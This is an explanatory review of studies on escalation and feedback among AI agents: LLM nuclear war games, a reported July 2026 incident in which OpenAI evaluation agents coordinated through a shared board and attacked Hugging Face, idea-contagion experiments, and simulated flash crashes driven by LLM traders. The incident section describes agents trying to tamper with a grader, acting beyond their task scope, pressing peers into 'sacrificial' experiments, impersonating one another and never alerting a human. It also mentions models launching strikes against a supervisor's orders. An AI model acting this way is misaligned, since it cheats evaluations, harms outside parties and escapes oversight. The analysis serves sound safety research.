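In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran war games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

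The models chose from 30 actions, with values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the values. Acts of conventional war had values below 125, nuclear threats began at 125, and actual nuclear strikes began at 450.

At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and both sides did in 95%. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but this probably overstates how often weapons were detonated, because the count includes every move at 450 or above on the escalation ladder, and the moves at 850 and 950 are only threats to destroy cities. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme moves (725 and 950), but the program, which sometimes escalated nuclear-level moves to simulate accidents, raised them to strategic nuclear war.

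No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of moves. This could reasonably count as backing down. The models also sometimes reduced their level of violence. They had little reason to concede under the rules, since the side on the higher rung gained territory and a large enough lead won the game.

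Deadlines had a dramatic effect on one model:

| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline | Average move, no deadline | Average move, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. In a contest for mineral rights, it wrote on the last turn that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

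The deadline may not fully explain this change, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the players read that a nuclear attack was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that "all options must be considered" if the regime faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

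### Two explanations for the same climb

A model may escalate because its rival just did, or because it would have escalated against anyone. A simple equation separates the two:

next move = d + r × rival's last move

Here d is the model's disposition, the level it would choose against a completely passive rival, and r is its reaction, the extra escalation for each point of escalation by the rival. If two copies of a model play each other and r is below one, both settle at d ÷ (1 − r). Three very different models can therefore end up at the same level:

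| Disposition, d | Reaction, r | Level against a copy of itself | Level against a rival held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 100 | 20 |

Feedback accounts for none of the first model's final escalation level and four-fifths of the third's. One trip round the loop passes through both players, as it did with the booksellers, so the third pair's loop gain is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. We can't distinguish these models by the final scores of games between copies, but we can by playing each against a passive opponent. Gradual escalation doesn't prove that a model is reacting to its opponent, since it may also escalate as a deadline approaches or as it loses ground.

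Counting the games in which any model used nuclear weapons can make a fixed tendency to use them look like escalation between the models. If two models each have a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on any turn, whatever the other does, the chance that at least one of them does so in a 20-turn game is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%.

### What the games show about reaction

Rivera and colleagues' results contain clear evidence of a disposition to escalate. On the first turn of a neutral game, no nation has acted yet, so the escalation on that turn can't be a reaction to a rival's move. It could come from the model or from the descriptions of the nations, several of which mention rivalries and territorial ambitions.

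The researchers also tried removing parts of the feedback loop. Neither banning messages nor deleting the list of past actions significantly changed the average escalation score. This suggests that the agents' reactions to one another matter less than they appear to in the transcripts, but with only ten games per version, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The agents also still read a daily summary of events, so they could react to an attack even without the list of past actions.

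The models' reasoning often mentions a rival's behaviour. One GPT-3.5 agent launched a nuclear attack on a neighbour after citing the neighbour's new nuclear weapons. But Rivera and colleagues caution that the stated reason may not have caused the choice.

Payne argues that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Rivals de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves and 27% of explicit conditional threats. But the other 73% of responses to those threats include rivals that neither escalated nor de-escalated. The study also doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated after milder moves. If that rate was also 25%, the nuclear moves had no effect on how often rivals de-escalated.

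GPT-5.2 provides some evidence against a strong reaction to a more aggressive rival, though the comparison covers only two games. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of it played for 40 turns without going above 125. In the same scenario, Claude went as high as 575 against GPT-5.2, which stayed at or below 250, no more than two rungs above its maximum against a copy.

Claude may have reacted in the opposite direction, becoming more aggressive when its opponent showed restraint. Payne thinks rivals escalated against GPT-5.2 because they had learned that it would not retaliate. In the equation, r would then be negative. Two players with a negative r would not drive each other upwards, but one could still escalate while the other stayed low.

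Models also choose nuclear options when no live rival is present. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a scripted history of nine rounds and asked only for the tenth and last move. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Even when the model's side was certain to win without a strike, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 runs in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. No feedback loop could form, because each model made only one move. The models could still have been reacting to the script, in which tension rose every round. Touchent did not test a calmer script.

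### The comparison that would settle it

A researcher could save a position from the middle of a game, change only the rival's last move, and ask the model for its next move many times. If the model's answers are equally aggressive whether the rival's last move was a protest or a missile strike, they reflect the model's disposition. If they become more aggressive as the rival's move does, the slope gives r. Multiplying the two players' slopes gives the loop gain. Every version of the prompt would have to show the same territory, because losing can also lead a model to escalate.

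War games between models need repeated runs because a model can make different choices in the same situation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered each question about a nuclear crisis five times, with the options in random order. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. In a war game, a change like that would look like a response to the rival's last move. Rivera and colleagues recommended pausing games just before an escalation and running the next step repeatedly, which would measure this randomness.

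The accidents in Payne's games could provide a second test without running new ones. They occurred at random, with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15% depending on how risky the model had judged the situation, and raised a move by one to three rungs. The rival saw only the harsher move. If accidents raised moves by 100 points on average and the rivals' next moves were 40 points higher than after similar turns without an accident, r would be about 0.4.

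Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne has published the full results, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. It reports that no model told its rival that a move had been unintended, although the prompt suggested doing so, and that rivals treated accidents as deliberate. The coding agents made the same mistake, but a model that interprets an accident as hostile doesn't necessarily respond with more force. With so few accidents, the estimate might also be too rough to settle the question.

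Studies of simpler games show that these comparisons are practical. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which researchers replaced one fixed opponent strategy with another partway through. The models detected the switch and adapted to it, though less well than people, so they do react to an opponent, at least in that game. Payne also summarises an earlier study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which Gemini retaliated against players who betrayed it, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when they did much worse as a result. Models may therefore differ a great deal in how strongly they react.

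### One model, four answers

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the 2026 studies, with very different results:

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: one question, five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: game without a deadline | 17% of games reached 450 or above |
| Payne: game with a deadline | 100% of games reached 450 or above |
| Touchent: final move against a defenceless rival, in English | 100% of runs |

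An answer and a whole game aren't comparable units, but the spread is too wide for that difference to explain all of it. In the prompt, Touchent described the task as an academic game and said that the leadership expected to win. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so calling the task a game removed a safeguard that might work in other settings.

The country a model advises also matters. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy between states. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other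 five models.

Newer models can also be sensitive to country names. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 played both sides of the same confrontation. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China.

The list of options may also leave out the action a model would otherwise choose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. The alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

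A model that narrates the game can also add to the escalation, a risk that Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls "escalation-through-adjudication". In Rivera and colleagues' games, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily summary whichever model was playing, and it was also the player with the highest escalation scores. Rivera and colleagues didn't expect the choice of narrator to affect the results much, but they didn't test another one. If GPT-3.5 described a minor dispute as a dangerous crisis, all eight nations would have read it on the next turn.

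Games between language models do not always escalate out of control. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) simulates a military crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The AI players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised League and Dawson because earlier studies had led them to expect escalation.

### Human players

Comparing models with human players helps show whether escalation comes from the models or from the game itself. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. Aggressiveness varied between models and also depended on whether a model wrote out a discussion among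 the players before giving the team's decision. These discussions contained little real interaction, and the models couldn't reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds.

That game had only two moves, so it can show a difference in disposition but not much about how a spiral builds over many turns. Payne's study had no human players. Giving people the same saved positions would show whether a model reacts more strongly than they do, which matters more for runaway feedback than whether it starts out more aggressive.

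Human players also know that nobody will die, though they may still feel the weight of a decision. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that actions had real consequences, and calling the game a pure simulation instead didn't significantly change average escalation. But telling a model that the stakes are real isn't the same as using it in a real crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the defence institute RUSI, argues that abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation and favours detailed ones informed by exercises with people. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is handing launch authority to a chatbot, and that the more realistic concern is models advising human strategists.

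### What lowered escalation

In Rivera and colleagues' war games, removing the nations' goals significantly reduced the share of violent and nuclear actions by GPT-3.5, but not by GPT-4 or Claude 2. A real adviser would need goals, so this result is more useful as a clue to why the model chose such actions than as a way to prevent them.

Touchent found a larger effect from language. With a Japanese prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate in the game it was already winning fell from 40% to zero, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 53% to 13%. To test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Since 93% is far above the original 40%, the instruction to write out its analysis in English seems to have made Sonnet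 more aggressive. Japanese had little or no effect on the models that launched almost every time.

Direct orders may not be enough to prevent escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Designers can enforce a limit by removing the option from the game, as Rivera and colleagues did for nations without nuclear weapons. They could also stop rewarding escalation. In Payne's game, threats to destroy cities earned less territory until one side had crossed the 450 threshold on the escalation ladder, but a player could remove that limit by launching a nuclear strike. A version that gave both sides points for every turn without fighting would show whether the models refuse to make concessions or were just playing to win.

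## The OpenAI agents that recruited each other in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. These agents chose to cooperate, unlike the players in the war games, who were rivals from the start. Nobody had asked for the attack, and many of the agents recognised that it was out of bounds.

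METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the group behaved. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* adds that the models were running under reduced safeguards.

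### From 53 agents to 1,200

Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of its tasks, though they didn't intend it. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used. On the evening of July 8, one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Others soon found it and replied. One of them reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

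| Time | Agents that had posted | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours after | 76 | 1,953 |
| End of July 13 | About 1,200 | Over 70,000, including files |

Membership grew from one agent to 53 in the first three hours, then growth slowed almost at once. If membership had kept multiplying at that rate, it would have reached about 2,800 after six hours. An agent generally had to find the board by itself, so membership depended heavily on how many agents were looking where it could be found. Many later members arrived after OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. The rise to 1,200 is therefore weak evidence that agents were recruiting each other.

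The behavior of agents already on the board is better evidence. METR looked at 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part early on July 11, and nearly all were by the afternoon.

### Reusing what others had found

When one agent posted a finding, others could use it and post improvements, which the first agent could then use. Of the messages and files that METR could classify, about half shared information or ideas. The investigators think the group reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

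The mailbox is a harmless example. On July 9, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages and announced it to the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own because the main list of messages had become too long. This one received messages. The next day, an agent copied another agent's mailbox within about seven minutes of seeing it, and the copy eventually held 124 entries. By July 13, roughly 19,500 messages had gone through mailboxes.

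So agents invented the mailbox independently at least twice, and other agents copied it. The investigators could distinguish invention from copying only because the agents' reasoning recorded where the idea had come from.

The same exchanges also corrected mistakes. The agents' virtual computers sometimes restarted without warning. One theory was that they were running short of memory, but other agents reported restarts when little memory was in use. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others soon showed that it was wrong. But a later forecast wasn't corrected in time, and some agents hurried their plans because of it, though the predicted wave never arrived.

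### "Peers doing it"

Agents also treated each other's conduct as a reason to carry on. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is the same feedback loop as conformity in a debate, except that the agents copied an action instead of an answer.

An agent with an unusually large budget coordinated some of the recruitment. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then gave out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Recipients often passed parts of the work on to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that could be traced back to the coordinator.

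It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others information. One such agent first agreed, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent seems to have given in, although METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

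OpenAI's training may have made its agents easy to recruit. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes an important reason the agents deferred to one another was that they had been trained to work as subagents, which take their tasks from an orchestrator. An agent trained this way may accept work from any agent that assigns it.

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had a model sort the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could express more than one reason.

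| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the test's grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to work on | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

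Nearly all of the agents wanted to know about the grader, while only about a quarter mentioned an assignment and about a fifth mentioned helping others. Peer influence therefore looks like a secondary reason for most agents. However, the investigators didn't have time to check the sorting in detail, and an agent can follow other agents without mentioning them in its reasoning.

Agents could also restrain each other. One agent asked the board whether it might email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. A different agent judged the activity on Hugging Face to be malicious and stayed out of it. Such restraint was rare. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. Some agents instead posted their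 concerns on the board, where only other participants would read them.

### The grader that didn't check

The agents' interest in the grader came almost entirely from a mistaken belief that it would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not reached the answer in the intended way. They had concluded this after reading the research paper describing the test, and their instructions supported it by saying that other approaches would fail. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

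Within hours of starting the board, the agents had answers that, as METR understands it, would have earned full marks. Instead of submitting them, they spent days on large projects to study, mislead or tamper with a check that did not exist. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find clues about how the grader worked.

The belief probably began as a correlated error, since the agents could all read the same paper and instructions. Their messages then turned it into a false consensus that new arrivals took as their starting point. For example, the founder of the board described the grader as strict in its handover notes, and its successor organised hundreds of agents on that basis. As with the misread bar chart at the manufacturer, the error itself did not grow, but much more work came to depend on it.

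The agents had little chance of discovering their mistake. An agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it couldn't report that a simple submission had passed. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the easy answers, because they thought that just seeing one would count against them. This discouraged the experiment that could have proved them wrong. Theories about restarts fared worse because any agent could see whether a restart had happened.

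Telling the agents how the grading worked would have removed the reason for most of these projects, but it would also have told them that cheating would pass. It might be safer to let an agent report that its task is impossible and give it credit if the report is correct. An agent with that option would have had much less reason to look for help.

### How much the group changed its members

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, interprets the incident as a group making its members' failings worse. Agents saw that their peers had begun the attack, and this seems to have helped the behaviour spread. But Anderson says how strongly the behaviour spread is not yet clear, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Their peers' example may mostly have justified what they were already inclined to do, which could also explain why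 no agent seems to have tried to report or stop the group.

A high rate of misconduct among the 1,200 agents on the board doesn't by itself show that the board caused it. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small and unusual minority. If 1,200 out of 20,000 agents would have cheated anyway, and only those 1,200 could find the board, then every agent on it would have cheated even if none had influenced another.

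Selection explains the timing less well. Most of the agents on the board were not attacking Hugging Face early on July 11, but by the afternoon they were, so something they read probably changed what they did. They may have been influenced by others joining, or by the news that morning that one agent had made a breakthrough. If it was the news, they were responding to a new opportunity, and an agent that had made the same discovery alone might have done the same.

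The investigators could not separate these explanations. Their analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it has no comparison group. They also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. With access, they could have given fresh copies the same tasks under three conditions: no board, a board that showed findings but not how many other agents were using them, and the full board. Comparing the first two conditions would measure the effect of shared findings, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of peers' conduct.

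The account of the agents' motives is also less reliable than the counts of agents and messages. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR worries that this may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no case of it lying.

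Even if the agents turn out to have influenced each other only weakly, Anderson sees a danger in their correlated errors, because something in a shared environment could make many copies of a model go wrong at once. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from another family. Anderson also expects rogue groups to drift towards more ambitious goals, but concedes that this group is only mixed evidence for that, because it kept to the modest aim of passing its test.

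### Ideas designed to spread

Controlled experiments show more clearly how bad behaviour passes between agents. Anderson cites one set as finding that the risk is currently easy to reduce. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and pass them on, and tested them in two settings.

The first was a team of six agents working on a shared coding project. One agent began with an idea and instructions to spread it. Another counted as infected only if its own notes clearly argued for the idea. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread in most of the models tested. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among copies of GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adoption was low when the first agent could message only one teammate.

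In the second setting, agents met in pairs and afterward remembered only what they had saved in files. As with a false claim, an idea spreads to a growing number of agents if each infected agent passes it on to more than one other. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured the chance of passing it on at each meeting for ideas that called for a particular action. The chance was about 0.55 when the infected agent had saved the idea in its standing instructions, so the number of infected agents would grow if each had two meetings. When the idea was saved in some other file, the chance was 0.17 and each agent would need six meetings.

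Ideas could change a great deal as they spread. One began as an argument for American dominance, but each agent put it in its own words, and after several meetings it had become a message about the importance of the agents' operating system and processors. Altered versions often spread as well as the originals, so a count of infected agents doesn't show whether they still hold the original belief.

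Giving agents a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas cut infection almost to zero, even against new versions that the researchers developed to get past it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. Agents with work to do were also less likely to pass an idea on, mostly because they got distracted. Ideas that relied on posts alone failed to spread on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the researchers found no evidence of a very successful one on Moltbook itself.

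It is less clear that these defences would have worked in July. A warning about ideas that spread themselves doesn't obviously apply to a useful tip from another agent with the same problem. In the experiments, having a task protected agents, but in July agents joined because of their task. Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents also had to be persuaded to do something unrelated to their work, whereas the agents on the board were getting help with what they were already trying to do. Anderson suggests that ideas may have spread weakly in the experiments partly because it is hard to simulate the ideas that would arise naturally in a real group.

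Reminding models of their instructions can backfire. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), models drifted towards antisocial behaviour while playing repeated three-player games in which a player can cooperate with the others or exploit them. Repeating their original instructions often made this worse. Reinforcing a model's existing traits worked better. The warning about self-spreading ideas may have succeeded because it named a specific danger, unlike a repeat of general instructions.

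Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that, without better safeguards, misaligned goals spreading between deployed models will probably soon prevent companies from making a convincing case that their models are not consistently working against them. This more pessimistic forecast is compatible with the experiments, which tested particular ideas on the models of early to mid-2026, mostly over short conversations.

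### Why HOLD and VETO didn't end it

By late on July 11, nearly every agent on the board had joined the attack, so it had little room left to grow. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. By early that day, all 11 agents that the analysis had identified as leading coordinators of the attack were gone. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. The attack had also produced little that helped with the grader, and the chief coordinator of the earlier cheating projects seemed to have lost interest. Activity had already fallen substantially when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

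The agents had their own signals for stopping an action. HOLD meant that others should leave something alone for now, VETO was used to block a proposal, and STOP was used to call off work in progress. Agents used these signals to avoid getting in each other's way, and the signals sometimes worked well. In one case, a file went missing and the agent responsible for it didn't answer. A teammate waited, announced a countdown in case anyone objected, and then restored the file from its own copy. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

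These conventions could have ended the attack only if an agent had used them to oppose the attack as a whole. Most of the agents that could have done so were trying to make it succeed, so they used vetoes to decide how to proceed. A check run by agents that share a goal is weak in the same way as a second opinion from a copy of the same model.

The conventions could make risky steps easier, because agents took silence as consent. One agent announced a high-stakes action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another found access to an outside company's service, noted that no HOLD applied, and concluded it was free to explore. Agents also ignored HOLDs, and one reacted furiously when it found that somebody had changed its files despite a HOLD.

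Nobody could be sure who had issued an order, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. At least 19 agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

The board outlasted many of the agents that used it. After July 13, a later group found it and adopted message signing from what the first group had left there. OpenAI had already erased an earlier board. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on July 4, and OpenAI paused several evaluations and replaced the affected service on July 6, which deleted all the messages. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day agents were writing to each other again. As with resetting the book price to $106, deleting the messages left the conditions that had produced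 them in place.

Staff had an earlier chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An automatic halt might have stopped the evaluation without leaving the decision to staff.

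## Flash crashes in markets with language model traders

Traders who react to each other only through prices can still produce a flash crash, a steep fall in prices that reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known example, on May 6, 2010, did not involve language models.

### The afternoon of May 6, 2010

Staff from two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in reports collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the main account at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless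 of the price or how quickly the sale went.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, were among the first buyers, but they avoid holding large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net. The high-frequency traders therefore passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts.

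Because the selling program followed volume, its own sales led it to sell more, creating a feedback loop. If each contract it sold changed hands n times within a minute, counting the first sale, the program would respond by selling another 0.09n contracts. This loop gain of 0.09n is above one only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times. With five trades per contract, the gain is 0.45, and the program ends up selling about 1.8 times as fast as it would if it responded only to other people's trading.

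Buyers were also disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official, reports that traders were offering to buy about 100,000 E-mini contracts in the morning, under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later. Firms that had pulled out of the stock market told the SEC they did so because prices were moving too fast, they had reached their own limits on positions or losses, or they suspected a fault in the data. So falling prices drove buyers away, and with fewer buyers, each sale pushed prices down further.

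The E-mini fell about 5% in five minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. Many individual shares did worse after that. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 levels, and some shares sold for a penny or less. Procter & Gamble was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose more than 25% in five minutes. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

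Analysts have disagreed about the fund's role, partly because it sold half of its contracts after the E-mini had begun to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' trades had the same relationship to the E-mini's price during the crash as on the three days before, so these traders don't seem to have panicked. But programs can drive a spiral without changing their rules, as the two booksellers' programs did.

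### Three models and 300 shares

Wang and Saxena tested whether language model traders could cause or deepen such a crash. They first measured how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would trade a holding of 300 shares. Each model saw 108 market snapshots three times and chose each time whether to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots combined nine price changes over the previous five minutes (from −6% to +6%), three stocks, and a holding that was either newly bought or 3% below its purchase price. Half of them included an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

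| Model | Sold after the headline | Behaviour without the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 77% | Never traded |
| DeepSeek | 100% | Sold after large falls if already losing money (89% of cases at −6%) |
| Gemini | 100% | Often bought after a fall if the holding was new, sometimes sold if losing money |

When a model sold, it sold all or nearly all of its shares. DeepSeek and Luna also usually sold after a headline about a chief executive's resignation or a cut in the company's forecast. A longer prompt with summaries from analysts and a cautious risk manager did not prevent this.

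The models also often sold in response to real hoaxes. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, and all three models always sold after reading a version of it. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold after a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, but Luna almost always held, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation.

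Testing with famous hoaxes can make a model look more careful than it is. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. When Wang and Saxena gave Gemini the original wording, it sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%, which suggests that its earlier caution came from recall of the event rather than an assessment of the claim.

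### A simulated market with one stock

Wang and Saxena then used these measured decisions to drive up to 800 simulated agents. Their market trades one stock for an hour, in steps of one second. The stock is always worth $100, so any lower price is an error. Each second, the price changes by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + chance

where λ (lambda) is the effect of one share on the price. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when prices become volatile, because buyers also became scarce in 2010.

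Value traders pull the price back towards $100. For every dollar the price is below that, they buy 80 shares a second. If someone else sells at a steady rate, the price falls until the value traders are buying just as fast, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

Wang and Saxena used two selling programs, and this formula predicts the effect of both quite well. The first sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula predicts a price fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6%. The second sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The predicted fall is $9.17, and the simulated fall was 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash.

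Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, but the agents don't all decide at the same moment. The interval comes from TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading system that took over four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. For each decision, the simulation looks up how often the model bought or sold in similar conditions instead of calling the model. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted a flash crash whenever the price fell at least 5% below $100.

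### Two hundred agents and one headline

Without agents, the fake SEC headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. With DeepSeek agents, the results were very different:

| DeepSeek agents | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The results for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these. In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. Investors with 400 agents lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping their shares. Someone who had bet against the stock before posting the headline would have made money without hacking any agents.

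With 200 agents, the crash depends on the timing of sales and on rising price impact, as well as on the number of shares sold. The headline reaches about 187 of the agents. If they sold steadily over 240 seconds, they would sell 233 shares a second and the price would fall by only about $2.90. But they sell in blocks of 300, and several blocks can arrive close together, just as volatility is making each share move the price more. The 200 agents never caused a crash when Wang and Saxena kept λ constant, or when each agent split its sale into four orders. With 400 agents, neither change prevented a crash.

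These crashes can happen without the agents reacting to each other. Luna did not respond to price changes in the original tests, so its agents would have sold even if they couldn't see the price. They sold together because they had all read the same false headline, which makes this a case of correlated errors. The amplification came from the market, where each burst of selling made the price more sensitive to the next.

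### Selling because the price fell

The other two tests had no headline, so agents could react only to prices. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents:

| Shock | No agents | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Smaller selling program | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Larger selling program | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

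All three models could start a crash by selling on bad news. Luna added nothing to the falls caused by the selling programs, while DeepSeek made both falls much worse. It sold when prices fell, and its sales lowered the price that other DeepSeek agents read. For the larger program, the amplification factor (the fall with agents divided by the fall without them) was about 1.9.

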